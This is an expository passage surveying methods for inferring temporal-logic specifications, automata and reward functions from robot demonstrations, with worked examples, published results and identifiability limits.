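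A bend in a path can reveal a boundary. Suppose a robot goes from (0, 0) to (4, 0) in two steps through a middle point (2, y), and the aim is to minimize the sum of the squared step lengths, 8 + 2y². The sum is smallest when the path is straight, with y = 0, but the demonstrator chose y = 1. At that point the sum increases at a rate of 4 per unit of y, so moving the middle point down slightly would have reduced it. An optimal demonstrator would have done so unless a boundary was in the way.

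The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions make this precise. For a cost c(y) and a constraint g(y) ≤ 0, every optimum (apart from some unusual cases) has a multiplier μ such that

c′(y) + μg′(y) = 0, μ ≥ 0 and μg(y) = 0.

The last condition makes μ zero unless the path touches the boundary. For the rule "y is at least b", g(y) = b − y, so the first condition gives μ = 4 and the last gives b = 1. For the rule "y is at most b", the first condition gives μ = −4, which isn't allowed. The learner can therefore infer where the boundary is and which side the demonstrator had to stay on.

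Fitting a limit tightly to the data can't settle the second point, because 1 is the tight value for both rules. Chou and colleagues compared their method with TeLEx on a similar problem, in which the demonstrator leaves the straight line to visit a box. Their method recovered the box from one path, while TeLEx returned different boxes depending on where its optimiser ended up, all of which fitted the path tightly.

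The KKT conditions concern small changes to a path. They take for granted the demonstrator's larger decisions about which regions to enter and when, so they can't show that the formula required those decisions. For this, Chou and colleagues search for cheaper paths in a loop:

1. Find the shortest formula, with region boundaries, that fits the demonstrations and rejects every path on a list of forbidden ones. The list starts empty.
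2. Plan a path that satisfies this formula and costs much less than one of the demonstrations.
3. If there is such a path, the true formula must reject it, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken something like it. Add it to the list and go back to step 1.
4. If there isn't, stop.

The search in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* also generates labelled examples, by relabelling paths.

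Step 3 assumes that the demonstrations are near-optimal, meaning each costs at most 1 + δ times as much as the cheapest path that satisfies the true formula, and that the learner knows δ. The learner then treats a path as forbidden only if it costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. If δ is too small, the learner may forbid a legal path that a clumsy demonstrator missed. If δ is large, the learner may miss real rules. With δ = 0.7, a path must cost less than 59% as much as the demonstration to count as forbidden, so if a rule made the demonstrator's path cost only 50% more than the shortcut, the learner would not mark any path as forbidden.

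To reduce the number of rounds, step 1 can also reject any formula that would have let the demonstrator lower the path's cost by skipping a visit to a region. Chou and colleagues prove that the loop returns a shortest formula under which every demonstration is optimal, if the planner in step 2 always finds a path when one exists. Their planner for robot arms and drones doesn't have that guarantee.

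The 2020 tests of the method covered three tasks. In the first, a simulated robot had to fetch a mug, go to a coffee machine and then reach a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. From one demonstration, the method learned everything except that the robot must visit the coffee machine before the goal, because the most efficient route on that map already passes the machine first. On a second map, the robot had to double back to get coffee. With both demonstrations, the method recovered the whole formula in two rounds.

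In the second task, a seven-joint arm had to press a tap's button, grasp a cup and carry it upright to a customer. The researchers gave the method two human demonstrations from virtual reality and rough estimates of where the regions were, and set δ to 0.7. The first candidate formula allowed the arm to grasp the cup before pressing the button and to tilt it on the way. The method rejected this formula after finding more efficient paths that did these things, and the third candidate was correct. Each round took 30 minutes. The method also ignored an irrelevant hand-off area, although both demonstrations passed through it.

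In the third task, a drone had to visit three regions and avoid a building. The method misidentified one of the regions as the building when given one demonstration. It found the right formula with two demonstrations, and with all four it also recovered the exact weights in the drone's cost function.

These methods need a known model of the dynamics. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) instead learns a local model from the demonstrations. It uses this model to generate nearby paths with a higher reward and treats them as examples of forbidden behaviour, so no robot has to break the rule to supply them. On simulated robots, the learned constraints were safer than those of earlier methods that also work from fixed data. But each constraint is a neural network that evaluates one state and action at a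 time, so it can't express rules about order.

### A search that competes with a planner

ILCL, the method of Cho and colleagues, finds shortcuts by reinforcement learning, so it needs a simulator and a known reward but no equations for the dynamics. Each round has three steps:

1. Collect traces from every policy trained so far.
2. Run the genetic search for a formula that these traces break and the demonstrations keep. A formula's score is the share of the policies' traces that break it, minus a penalty for length. The share counts as zero if even one demonstration breaks the formula.
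3. Train a new policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the formula.

If a formula misses part of the true rule, the new policy will tend to violate that part, and the next search must find a formula that forbids the violation. For example, if the formula forbids only red regions but the robot should also avoid blue ones, the new policy may cut through blue on its way to the goal. The zero in step 2 makes the method fragile, because one failed attempt among 100 demonstrations would eliminate the true formula.

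In step 3, the program can check whether a trace broke the formula only when the trace ends, and policies learn slowly from late signals. The program therefore adds the automaton's memory state to the world state and assigns each step the average violation cost of the past traces that contain that step. This cost has a fixed part for breaking the formula and a part that grows as robustness becomes more negative. After a set number of rounds, ILCL returns the formula whose policy acts most like the demonstrator.

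Cho and colleagues tested ILCL on four simulated tasks, then retrained policies under the learned formulas in new environments. The last column of the table shows, for one learned formula per task, how often traces that satisfy the formula still break the true rule.

| Task | True rule | Demonstrations | New environments | True rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Never enter red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | Larger, with different regions | 1.3% |
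| Navigation 2 | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | Larger, with different regions | 18.5% |
| Wiping | Press firmly between two points and don't touch the surface before them | 100 | Wavy surfaces | 0% |
| Peg insertion | Once the peg tilts, keep it against the hole, and hold it against the gripper until it is in | 100 | Holes tilted 45 or 90 degrees, against 10 at most in training | 11.2% |

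In the first navigation task, the learned distances were 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081, compared with true distances of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.08. The formula for the second task is looser than the true rule, because an agent that starts on red satisfies the formula without visiting green or blue.

In the training environments, ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task. Its highest rate was 32.5%, in the first navigation task, which was 50.4% lower than the best competing method's rate. In the new environments, every competing method broke the rule in more than 85.9% of traces, except one that did better at wiping but often got stuck at the starting point.

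ILCL broke the rule in 63.3% of traces when it inserted pegs into new holes. Cho and colleagues blame the strict measure, which counts one slightly wrong step as a failure, and the training in step 3, which accepts some violations in exchange for reward. The 11.2% in the table, which excludes traces that break the learned formula, supports the second explanation. Three of the five competing methods can only forbid individual states and actions, so they could not have expressed these rules. All the methods received the measurements that the true rules depend on, such as the distance to the nearest red region.

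The researchers reused the learned peg formula on a real arm, with holes tilted by −25, 60 and 90 degrees. After four hours of training for each hole, the arm inserted the peg and kept it in contact throughout. They present this as a demonstration and give no success rate.

### Unnoticed shortcuts and other motives

All methods that start from a known goal assume that the demonstrator knew about the shortcut and would have liked to take it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping keeps the shopper from noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more.

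The same mistake can produce a false rule. In the example with the avoided tile, suppose one person gave all ten demonstrations, and there was a 10% chance that this person didn't know the tile was passable. Without a rule, all ten demonstrations would then avoid the tile with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.1. The odds for the rule fall from 9,500 to 1 to 10 to 1, and more demonstrations from the same person can't raise them above that. One demonstration from each of ten people, each with an independent 10% chance of not knowing, would give odds of about 2,400 to 1. A learner should therefore prefer a few demonstrations from each of several people to many from one person.

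Freedman and colleagues simulated robots that were wrong about which paths a person had considered. In most of their random cases, the mistake didn't change the robot's behaviour. The average loss was largest when the person had overlooked the best path and the robot had also overlooked some paths the person did consider. In another test, the best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal, but the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal. The robot assumed the person had rejected the best path and learned a badly wrong reward. The experiments concern rewards, but a learner of rules draws the same inference from a path not taken.

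A demonstrator may also avoid a tile out of dislike. They would cross a disliked tile if the detour were long enough, but would never break a rule, so demonstrations on a map with a very long detour could distinguish the two. Scobee and Sastry's test with volunteers could not, because the reward they learned from people in the empty space depended only on distance. A habit of leaving a wide margin around the obstacle would therefore look like a rule.

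Even a perfect demonstrator's caution can lead a learner to infer a rule that forbids too much. A driver who must not hit a tree also has to avoid every combination of position and speed from which a crash is inevitable. Qadri and colleagues prove that forbidding those states too doesn't change how an optimal driver behaves, so optimal driving can't reveal which rule the driver had. They also prove that an idealised form of the game between rule and policy, which ILCL adapts, recovers the larger set of forbidden states.

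The larger set depends on the vehicle. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it has no room to swerve, a learner that watches it will infer that no vehicle may be within 25 metres of a wall at that speed. A lorry that brakes half as hard needs 50 metres, so it could obey the learned rule and still be too close to stop.

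## Searching for formulas and automata

A learner can use likelihood to rank specifications only after a person or a program has proposed them. The 2018 maximum-entropy method searched 930 formulas in order of implication, the template method sampled clauses from a fixed list, and other programs used genetic search to generate formulas. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues searched all finite automata over the gridworld's four colours. They name three obstacles: the class is infinite, the learner doesn't know how much memory the task needs, and there is no gradient to guide the search.

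Five memory states are enough for the whole gridworld task. An automaton of that size has 20 transitions, one for each pair of state and colour, and each transition can lead to any of the five states. Any subset of the states can be accepting, so there are 5²⁰ × 2⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁵, such automata. About 10¹⁴ remain if those that differ only in how their states are numbered are counted once. The causal-entropy model requires a new planner for each automaton, so an exhaustive search would take about four million years at one second per planner.

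A method that learns reward weights can raise a weight slightly and keep raising it if the demonstrations become more probable. An automaton can't be adjusted gradually in this way, because redirecting one transition can change how it classifies thousands of traces or have no effect on any of them.

### The smallest formula that fits labelled traces

Labels make the search easier, because a program can check a formula against a labelled trace without any planning. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) turn the search for a formula into a satisfiability problem and give it to a SAT solver. They look for the smallest formula consistent with the labels, because a large one is trivial to find. For each pair of a good and a bad trace, a program can use a string of "next" operators to describe the first position where they differ. Combining these descriptions gives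 a formula that fits the examples perfectly but doesn't generalize to other traces.

The size of a formula is its number of distinct subformulas. Neider and Gavran draw these as numbered nodes, with each operator pointing to nodes that have lower numbers. For a formula of size n, the solver must settle three groups of yes-or-no variables:

- which proposition or operator sits at each node;
- which nodes are its left and right children;
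- whether the subformula at each node holds at each position of each trace.

Constraints link the third group to the first two. For example, if node 2 is "eventually" and its child is node 1, then node 2 is true at a position exactly when node 1 is true there or later. The top node must also be true at the start of every good trace and false at the start of every bad one. The program starts at n = 1 and raises n by one until the solver finds a solution. Neider and Gavran write the constraints for infinite traces that eventually repeat, but the method also works for finite ones.

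Consider an example with one good trace (plain, yellow), one bad trace (plain, plain), and yellow as the only proposition. With n = 1, the only formula is "yellow", which is false at the start of the good trace, so the solver finds no solution. With n = 2, the problem has 28 variables, and node 1 must be "yellow". The table shows some of the choices for node 2.

| Formula | Good trace (positions 0, 1) | Bad trace (positions 0, 1) | Consistent? |
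|---|---|---|---|
| eventually yellow | true, true | false, false | yes |
| next yellow | true, false | false, false | yes |
| always yellow | false, true | false, false | no |
| ¬yellow | true, false | true, true | no |

The solver may return either of the first two formulas, since Neider and Gavran do not rank formulas of equal size. A second good trace (plain, plain, yellow) would rule out "next yellow".

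In 2018 they tested the method on 192 sets of random traces, sorted by common formula patterns. It often ran out of time once a set held more than about 200 traces of length ten. A faster variant finds small formulas for subsets of the traces and joins them in a decision tree. With its best settings it finished every set, taking an average of 21 seconds, but its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large.

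With only five demonstrations, the size of the formula is a greater obstacle than the number of traces. The whole gridworld task, in the future-time form given earlier, has 15 distinct subformulas. Finding the smallest automaton consistent with labelled examples is *NP-hard*, a result that E. Mark Gold published in 1978 and that Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) cite in *L\*LM*. A method that was fast in every case would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows such a method. *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (2021) cites a stronger result, that approximating the smallest automaton to within any polynomial bound is also hard. For formulas, Fahim and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Bordais, Neider and Roy, *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard*. These results concern the worst case,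 and SAT solvers often do well on small examples.

### Learning without bad examples

If every example is good, the smallest consistent formula is "true". Following earlier work on automata, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, replace the missing bad examples with two requirements. The learned specification must have size at most n, and no other specification within that size may accept all the examples while accepting a strictly smaller set of traces.

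Suppose the examples, leaving out plain tiles, are "yellow" and "blue, brown, yellow". The bound on the number of memory states then strongly affects what the learner can return.

| Bound | A possible answer | Charging while wet |
|---|---|---|
| 3 states | any mixture of blue and brown, then one yellow | allowed |
| 4 states | any number of blue-brown pairs, then one yellow | forbidden |
| 4 states | yellow alone, or blue, any number of browns (even none), then yellow | allowed |
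| 5 states | the two examples and nothing else | forbidden |

Neither of the four-state answers contains the other, so both meet the requirements, but the algorithm returns only one. The bound on states serves the same purpose as a prior in a Bayesian method, and five states are already enough to memorise the examples. The preference for small sets resembles the size principle, since a smaller set nested in a larger one can't have a higher random satisfaction rate. But this method needs no dynamics, and it doesn't measure how much smaller the set is.

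To find an automaton, Roy and colleagues start with one that accepts every sequence. A SAT solver then looks for an automaton within the size bound that accepts all the examples but only a strict subset of the sequences the previous one accepts, and the program repeats this until none exists. The strict subset condition is easy to check, because if it holds for two n-state automata, they must disagree on some sequence of at most n² steps. In a 2022 test on 28 random automata, this method took about a seventh as many rounds as the earlier one but slightly more time.

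For formulas, the corresponding bound on the length is 2 to the power 2ⁿ⁺¹, or 2²⁰⁴⁸ for n = 10. The researchers used a length of 8 instead and gave up the guarantee. Given 10,000 traces from each of 12 common patterns, the method learned a formula at least as specific as the true one for five of the patterns. On simulated drone flights, it produced readable rules such as "a change in yaw angle always comes with a change in roll angle".

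The method trusts every example completely, so a single demonstration that the wind blew into lava would force the learner to accept lava.

### Guessing labels from demonstrations

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* doesn't treat the demonstrations as labelled examples. It uses them to guess labels for paths that the demonstrator did not take. The aim is to find the most probable task under the posterior given earlier, which means minimising the task's *energy*, its description length in bits plus the surprise of the demonstrations. The search repeats four steps:

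1. Fit a small automaton to the current list of labelled examples, which starts empty.
2. Plan for that automaton, and find where a change in the value of the alternatives would most reduce the surprise of the demonstrations.
3. Draw a path that leaves the demonstration at that point, and give it the label opposite to the automaton's verdict.
4. Add the path to the list and return to step 1.

Step 2 supplies the missing gradient. The last point that a path shares with the demonstrations is its *pivot*. All the paths that leave at one pivot affect the probability of the demonstrations only through a single number, the pivot value. This value is the softened maximum over the moves the agent didn't make if the pivot is one of its decisions, and the average over the outcomes that didn't occur if the pivot is a gust of wind. A single ten-step demonstration has about 20 pivots, however many automata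 there are, and the surprise changes smoothly with their values.

Let h be the surprise and Vₖ the value at pivot k. The derivative is

∂h/∂Vₖ = Σ (pᵢₖ − pⱼₖ),

where the sum runs over the agent's recorded choices. Each choice leads from a decision point i to the point j just after the chosen action. The term pᵢₖ is the probability that the modelled agent, starting at i, leaves the demonstration at k.

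If the modelled agent would have made the recorded move with probability 0.25, that choice contributes 0.75 − 0 = 0.75 to the derivative at the decision itself. Lowering the value of the other moves by 1 raises the probability of the recorded move to 0.48 and cuts its surprise from 1.39 to 0.74. The gust that could have followed the move, with probability 1/32, contributes 0.25/32 − 1/32, or −0.023, so raising the value of being blown off course would make the recorded move slightly less surprising. The choice can therefore be explained by supposing either that the alternatives were worse than they looked or that the chosen move was less risky.

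If the derivative is positive, the program draws a path that the current automaton accepts and tentatively marks it as a violation. If the derivative is negative, the program draws a path that the automaton rejects and tentatively marks it as a success.

### One step on the gridworld

The current candidate is "charge and avoid lava", and the demonstration is the one in which the agent slips into the water and detours to a brown tile. Under this candidate, the most surprising choice is the move towards the brown tile, because a short path leads from the water straight to a charger. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues report that with a 15-step horizon the derivative at this pivot is positive and larger than at any other. The program therefore samples the short path, whose colours are "blue, yellow". The candidate accepts this path, so the program marks it as a violation.

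The next automaton must reject "blue, yellow", and it might do so by banning water altogether. The agent would then have failed as soon as it slipped into the water. A modelled agent with nothing left to gain would move at random, so the real agent's purposeful detour would be surprising again. The derivative at the end of the recorded path would be negative, so the program could draw a continuation to the charger, "blue, brown, yellow", and mark it as a success. An automaton that fits both guesses, rejecting "blue, yellow" and accepting "blue, brown, yellow", has to treat drying off as relevant.

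Anyone who implements the method should follow the prose, not the printed algorithm. The algorithm chooses a pivot with probability proportional to exp(−|∂h/∂Vₖ|/β), which favours small derivatives, whereas the text and the gridworld example favour large ones. With the experiments' β of 1/500 and the derivatives 0.75 and −0.023 from above, the printed formula favours the gust over the decision by about 10¹⁵⁸ to 1. Removing the minus sign reverses those odds. The pseudo-code in the appendix also reverses the test for accepting a new candidate, and it resets the search to the candidates with the highest energy instead of the lowest, as in the text.

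Wrong guesses are inevitable, so the search uses simulated annealing. It always accepts a candidate with lower energy, and accepts one whose energy is higher by d with probability exp(−d/T). The temperature T falls from 101 to 1 over 100 rounds, so a candidate whose energy is higher by 10 has a 91% chance of being accepted at the start and almost no chance at the end. Every ten rounds, the search returns to one of the better lists of examples it has seen. In step 1, a SAT solver lists the 20 smallest automata that fit the examples, and the program samples one, favouring smaller ones.

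### Results from one and two demonstrations

In the easier of the two 2021 experiments, the learner knew in advance that the task required charging and avoiding lava. It received one unfinished demonstration, the one with the slip and detour described above. In the harder experiment, it knew nothing about the task and received two complete demonstrations, and the second went directly to a charger.

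The researchers compared the method with two others, one that listed automata from the smallest up and one that used the same search but chose pivots at random. In the easier experiment, the guided search found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. In both experiments, it reached low energies in far fewer rounds than either alternative. It learned that an agent that touches water must visit a brown tile before a yellow one. In the harder experiment, it also learned, after about 15 rounds, that lava is a permanent failure.

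| Running time (seconds) | Guided search | Random pivots | Listing by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration, part of the task known | 353 | 464 | 820 |
| Two demonstrations, nothing known | 542 | 764 | 617 |

The method's advantage is smaller in time than in rounds, and in the harder experiment its time advantage over listing by size was only 12%. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues think even these times overstate their method's advantage, because the alternatives tried more distinct automata and so had to build more planners. The learned automata also treated some traces after charging differently from the true automaton, but the map and horizon made this difference nearly impossible to detect.

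The method has a weakness when two actions do the same thing. If another action has the same effect as the last move of a successful demonstration, the program may treat that action as a rejected alternative and mark the demonstration's own sequence of colours as a violation. The proposed remedy is to treat all actions as equivalent until some candidate task gives them different values.

### Corrupted traces

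Errors in the recording can also make a demonstration misleading. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022) describes methods that tolerate wrong labels. The method of Fahim and colleagues also works from labelled traces. It can replace each recorded trace with a nearby one and may leave a fixed share of the traces unexplained, up to a quarter in the tests.

Their July 2026 results are more modest than one might expect from the claim that the method gets closer to the truth. The table gives four of the ten tests. The standard method, Flie, allows for wrong labels but not corrupted traces. The results in the last two columns also used a list of propositions that the formula must contain.

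| True formula | Flie | Flie with required propositions | Fahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| always((hot ∧ occupied) → next cooling) | next hot | cooling → always occupied | always(cooling → occupied) |
| always(x₁ → always x₀) | ¬x₁ | x₁ → always x₀ | always(x₁ → x₀) |
| always ¬x₀ | always x₀ | ¬x₀ | ¬x₀ |
| eventually x₀ | x₀ | x₀ | x₀ |

No method recovered the exact formula in any of the ten tests. In the first row, the true rule requires the cooling to come on one step after the room is hot and occupied. The formula in the last column reverses the implication, so a controller that never switches on the cooling would satisfy it. Fahim and colleagues acknowledge the reversal and call their results preliminary. Their method also searches for the smallest formula, and being able to edit or ignore traces probably makes it easier to lose an operator such as "always". The method took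 up to 73 seconds on these tests, compared with about 8 for Flie.

### Merging similar histories

If every demonstration succeeds, a learner can avoid both planning and SAT solving. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, published in January 2026, starts with a tree of all the demonstrated sequences and merges branches that continue in similar ways. This produces an automaton with a probability on each transition, which the method treats as the demonstrator's preferences. From 1,000 simulated traces of an underwater robot's task, it recovered the true automaton's structure and estimated every probability to within 0.02.

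The paper also reuses the five demonstrations from the 2018 gridworld experiment. Merging took under 0.01 seconds, compared with 95 seconds for the 2018 search. The learned automaton requires the agent to charge and to dry off after water, but it also requires the agent to reach the charger one step after leaving the drying tile. All the demonstrations that included drying happened to do this. The 2018 grammar had no "next" operator, so it couldn't express this requirement. The speeds are also hard to compare because the 2018 method spent its time computing how often a random agent would satisfy each formula, which merging doesn't do.

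A hand-set parameter controls how readily the program merges branches. At 0.4, the program gave the result above. At 4, it gave an automaton that required only charging and ignored lava. The paper's remedy is to supply a safety formula and allow two branches to merge only if they have the same status under it, so the learned automaton never accepts an unsafe trace. In this test, however, the safety formula banned lava, as well as charging for ten steps after water unless the agent dried off first, so two of the task's three rules came mostly from the designer.

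### Language models as a source of labels

A person who can't write a formula may still be able to describe most of a task in words. *L\*LM* adds such a description to the surprise-guided search. In each round, the program finds two small automata that fit the current labels, picks a sequence on which they disagree, and asks a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, whether that sequence is acceptable. The model must end its answer with "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the program ignores "unsure". The language model takes the place of a human teacher, but the final automaton must still fit every label that the program keeps.

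Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested this in 2024 on the same gridworld with two demonstrations. They used two descriptions of the task, one with all three rules and one without the drying rule, and allowed the model between 0 and 32 questions per round. With no questions, which is the 2021 method alone, the search ended before it found an automaton with energy as low as the true one's. The method had looked better in the 2021 comparison, which measured it only against its rivals. More questions generally led to lower energy, and many runs found exactly the right automaton.

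The demonstrations were still necessary. Even when the description contained every rule, the search took 5 to 15 rounds to find a good automaton, perhaps partly because the model's answers were unreliable. In the published transcript, the model typically checks a sequence against only one rule before answering, which is enough to reject a sequence but not to accept one.

Letting the model answer "unsure" clearly improved the results. Without that option, the model often expressed doubt in its reasoning and then invented an answer, which led to automata with features that neither the description nor the demonstrations supported. The researchers had also asked a model to write the whole automaton at once, which produced seemingly random structures. Both findings come from models now well over two years old, and stronger ones may do better.

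## What demonstrations leave undetermined

Several tasks can explain a set of demonstrations equally well. On a map without lava, an agent that wants to charge behaves exactly like one that wants to charge and avoid lava. Both formulas have the same likelihood, so the learner's choice depends on its prior, which usually favours the shorter formula. More demonstrations on the same map would not distinguish them. A learner may also mistake a clumsy agent for one with an easier task, and it can't learn a rule about something that none of its propositions describes.

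### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Researchers have worked out the first of these ambiguities most fully for rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, suppose that an observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the exact action probabilities of a causal-entropy agent. With a rationality coefficient of 1, pick any number v(s) for each state. The reward

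R(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

then makes π the agent's policy and v(s) the value of each state. Behaviour fixes only the first term. A grid with 64 tiles and four moves has 256 unknown rewards. The policy supplies 192 independent numbers, because the probabilities on each tile sum to 1, so 64 remain free.

For example, suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can move to a plain tile or a yellow one at every step, and chooses yellow 80% of the time. Each row of the table gives the rewards that follow from one choice of v, with v(plain) = 0. All three sets of rewards produce the observed behaviour.

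| v(yellow) | Plain to yellow | Plain to plain | Yellow to yellow | Yellow to plain | Choice of yellow if γ were 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 80% |
| 1.54 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.07 | −0.07 | 68% |
| 10 | −9.22 | −1.61 | 0.78 | 8.39 | 7% |

In the first row, the agent gets more reward for moving to yellow, and in the second, for already being there. In the third, it gets a large penalty for entering yellow and an offsetting reward for leaving. Reward functions that differ by such offsetting amounts on entry and exit differ by *potential shaping*.

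The last column suggests that watching the same agent under a different discount factor could help settle the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that a second discount factor, or a second world with sufficiently different dynamics, fixes the reward up to a constant added everywhere, which never affects behaviour. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the second world isn't different enough if shaping the true reward one way in the first world and another way in the second gives the same new reward. Even a sufficient difference can be hard to detect if it is small. If the second discount factor were 0.89, the agent in the second row would choose yellow 79.8% of the time instead of 80%, and an observer would need about 100,000 choices to notice.

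*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to other demonstrators and other data. An optimal demonstrator reveals less than a noisy one, because its choices show which actions are best but not by how much. If the data are traces, they also leave undetermined the rewards for moves that the agent could never reach, which is the lava problem stated for rewards. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for continuous states and actions.

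Demonstrations leave more undetermined if the reward depends on where a move ends up, because only the reward's average over the possible outcomes affects behaviour. Suppose an agent earns 3.1 whenever the wind blows it off course and loses 0.1 whenever it doesn't. With a wind probability of 1/32, the average is zero, so the reward has no effect. On a map where some tiles have wind half the time, the average on those tiles is 1.5, and the agent would seek them out. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any average value under the new ones. Cao and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and the action.

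### Formulas and machines that fit the same behaviour

Demonstrations can determine a specification more fully than a reward, because a specification scores a whole trace as 1 or 0 and so can't be shaped. In a deterministic world, a maximum-entropy agent with λ above zero produces each satisfying trace e^λ times as often as each violating one. Unlimited demonstrations would therefore show which possible traces satisfy the task, unless all or none do, in which case the agent acts at random. In a stochastic world, two specifications can still lead to the same choices if they differ only in which outcome of a fair coin flip counts as success.

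Demonstrations can't show whether the task formula accepts traces that are impossible in the agent's environment. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) gives an example from a simulated taxi. "Eventually deliver" and "eventually pick up, and from then on eventually deliver" are different formulas, but the taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up, so every possible trace satisfies both or neither.

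Shehab and colleagues call two reward machines *policy-equivalent* in a given world if they lead to the same *prefix-tree policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each state after each possible sequence of propositions. No amount of behaviour in that world can distinguish policy-equivalent machines.

The prefix-tree policy covers infinitely many histories, but the learner needs only those of up to |S|u² steps, where |S| is the number of world states and u is an upper bound on the number of memory states. If the true machine and a candidate run side by side, there are at most |S|u² combinations of a world state and the two machines' memory states, so any longer history must repeat one. Cutting out the loop leaves a shorter history that ends in the same combination, so any disagreement after a long history also appears after a short one.

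In one example, an agent patrols four rooms in order on a four-by-four grid. The bound on the depth needed is 16 × 4² = 256 steps, but six steps were enough for the program to narrow the candidates to six machines, all of them the true one with its memory states numbered differently. In another example, a robot must stack blocks in arrangement a and then b without passing through d. After success it receives a reward of 1 at every step. If it passes through d, it gets a quick 0.2 and then nothing. In either case nothing it does afterwards matters, so it moves at random, and this behaviour can't distinguish permanent success from permanent failure. Over 1,000 four-state machines fitted the robot's behaviour to depth eight, and so did a machine with only three states.

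### A clumsy agent or an easier task

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent's behaviour follows from its goal. If the observer is wrong about how the agent errs, extra data can make the conclusion worse. In the earlier comparison of scores, random actions reached yellow 20% of the time, and did so without touching red 5% of the time. Suppose a demonstrator always reaches yellow and tries to avoid red, but touches it in 40% of attempts. The 2018 maximum-entropy score is 1.61 nats per demonstration for "reach yellow" and 1.14 for "reach yellow and avoid red". After 20 demonstrations, the odds favour "reach yellow" by about 11,000 to 1, although an agent that reached yellow without caring about red would have touched red 75% of the time. This happens because, under the model, a clumsy agent fails as a random one does, usually by not reaching yellow at all.

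Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone rules out no reward if the observer assumes no model of the person's mistakes. They call the function that turns a reward into a policy a *planner*, and it contains all of a person's biases and limitations. A planner and a reward explain the person's behaviour if together they produce the observed policy. Any reward can do this when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. Watching the person in more environments doesn't change this.

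Preferring the simplest explanation might seem to solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Anyone who has both can compute the policy with one short instruction, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the policy itself. But three absurd explanations are hardly longer than that:

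- the person wants nothing, and the planner always outputs the observed policy;
- the person gets a reward of 1 for each action they happen to take, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
- the person gets −1 for each action they take, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, some explanations are shorter than the one most people would accept, which has real goals and real biases. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise instead of maximise also gives the same behaviour from the opposite goals, and the description is about as long. The 2018 score had a small version of this problem, since "charge" and "never charge" scored equally until the researchers assumed that demonstrators do at least as well as chance.

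One reply is that description length depends on the programming language, so the sensible explanation could be the shortest in a contrived language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this but argue that any reasonable language can express "ignore the reward" or "reverse the sign" briefly. Another reply treats human biases as the best use of limited computation, which would constrain the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approach extremely difficult in practice, and object that it assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for. They propose adding assumptions that no observation can supply, such as that people are close to noisily rational.

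Specification inference already fixes the planner, often as the causal-entropy model, and applies the preference for simplicity only to the task. This excludes the absurd explanations, but the result depends on how accurate the fixed planner is.

Real people don't match any of the standard planners exactly, so it matters which discrepancies are harmless. Under Skalse and Abate's general test for rewards, a discrepancy is harmless only if the real demonstrator acts exactly as the modelled one would under a harmlessly altered reward. If the learner needs the correct ranking of policies, the harmless alterations are potential shaping, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and changes that preserve each action's average reward over its outcomes. A wrong rationality coefficient is harmless because it has the same effect as multiplying every reward by a positive number. A demonstrator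 who overlooks a shortcut acts like a modelled agent that dislikes it, which may change the ranking.

### Where the propositions come from

Most of these methods start with propositions that a person has chosen. With signal temporal logic, a learner can fit thresholds, but a person still decides what to measure. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer the propositions and the reward machine together. Their learner is given the tiles the agent visited and the probability of each action after each history, but not the colours, rewards or memory states. As in their earlier method, the machine must end in different memory states after any two histories that lead the agent to act differently on the same tile. A SAT solver now finds both the tile labels and the machine.

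In one test on a four-by-four grid, a robot repeatedly collected an item and delivered it while avoiding a danger zone. From histories of up to nine steps, the program gave separate labels to the pickup tile, the drop-off tile and the four dangerous tiles, and one shared label to the rest. The inferred labels have no names and belong to particular tiles, so a robot can't use them to identify dangerous tiles on another map. Shehab and colleagues expect that larger problems will require learning the labels from perception.

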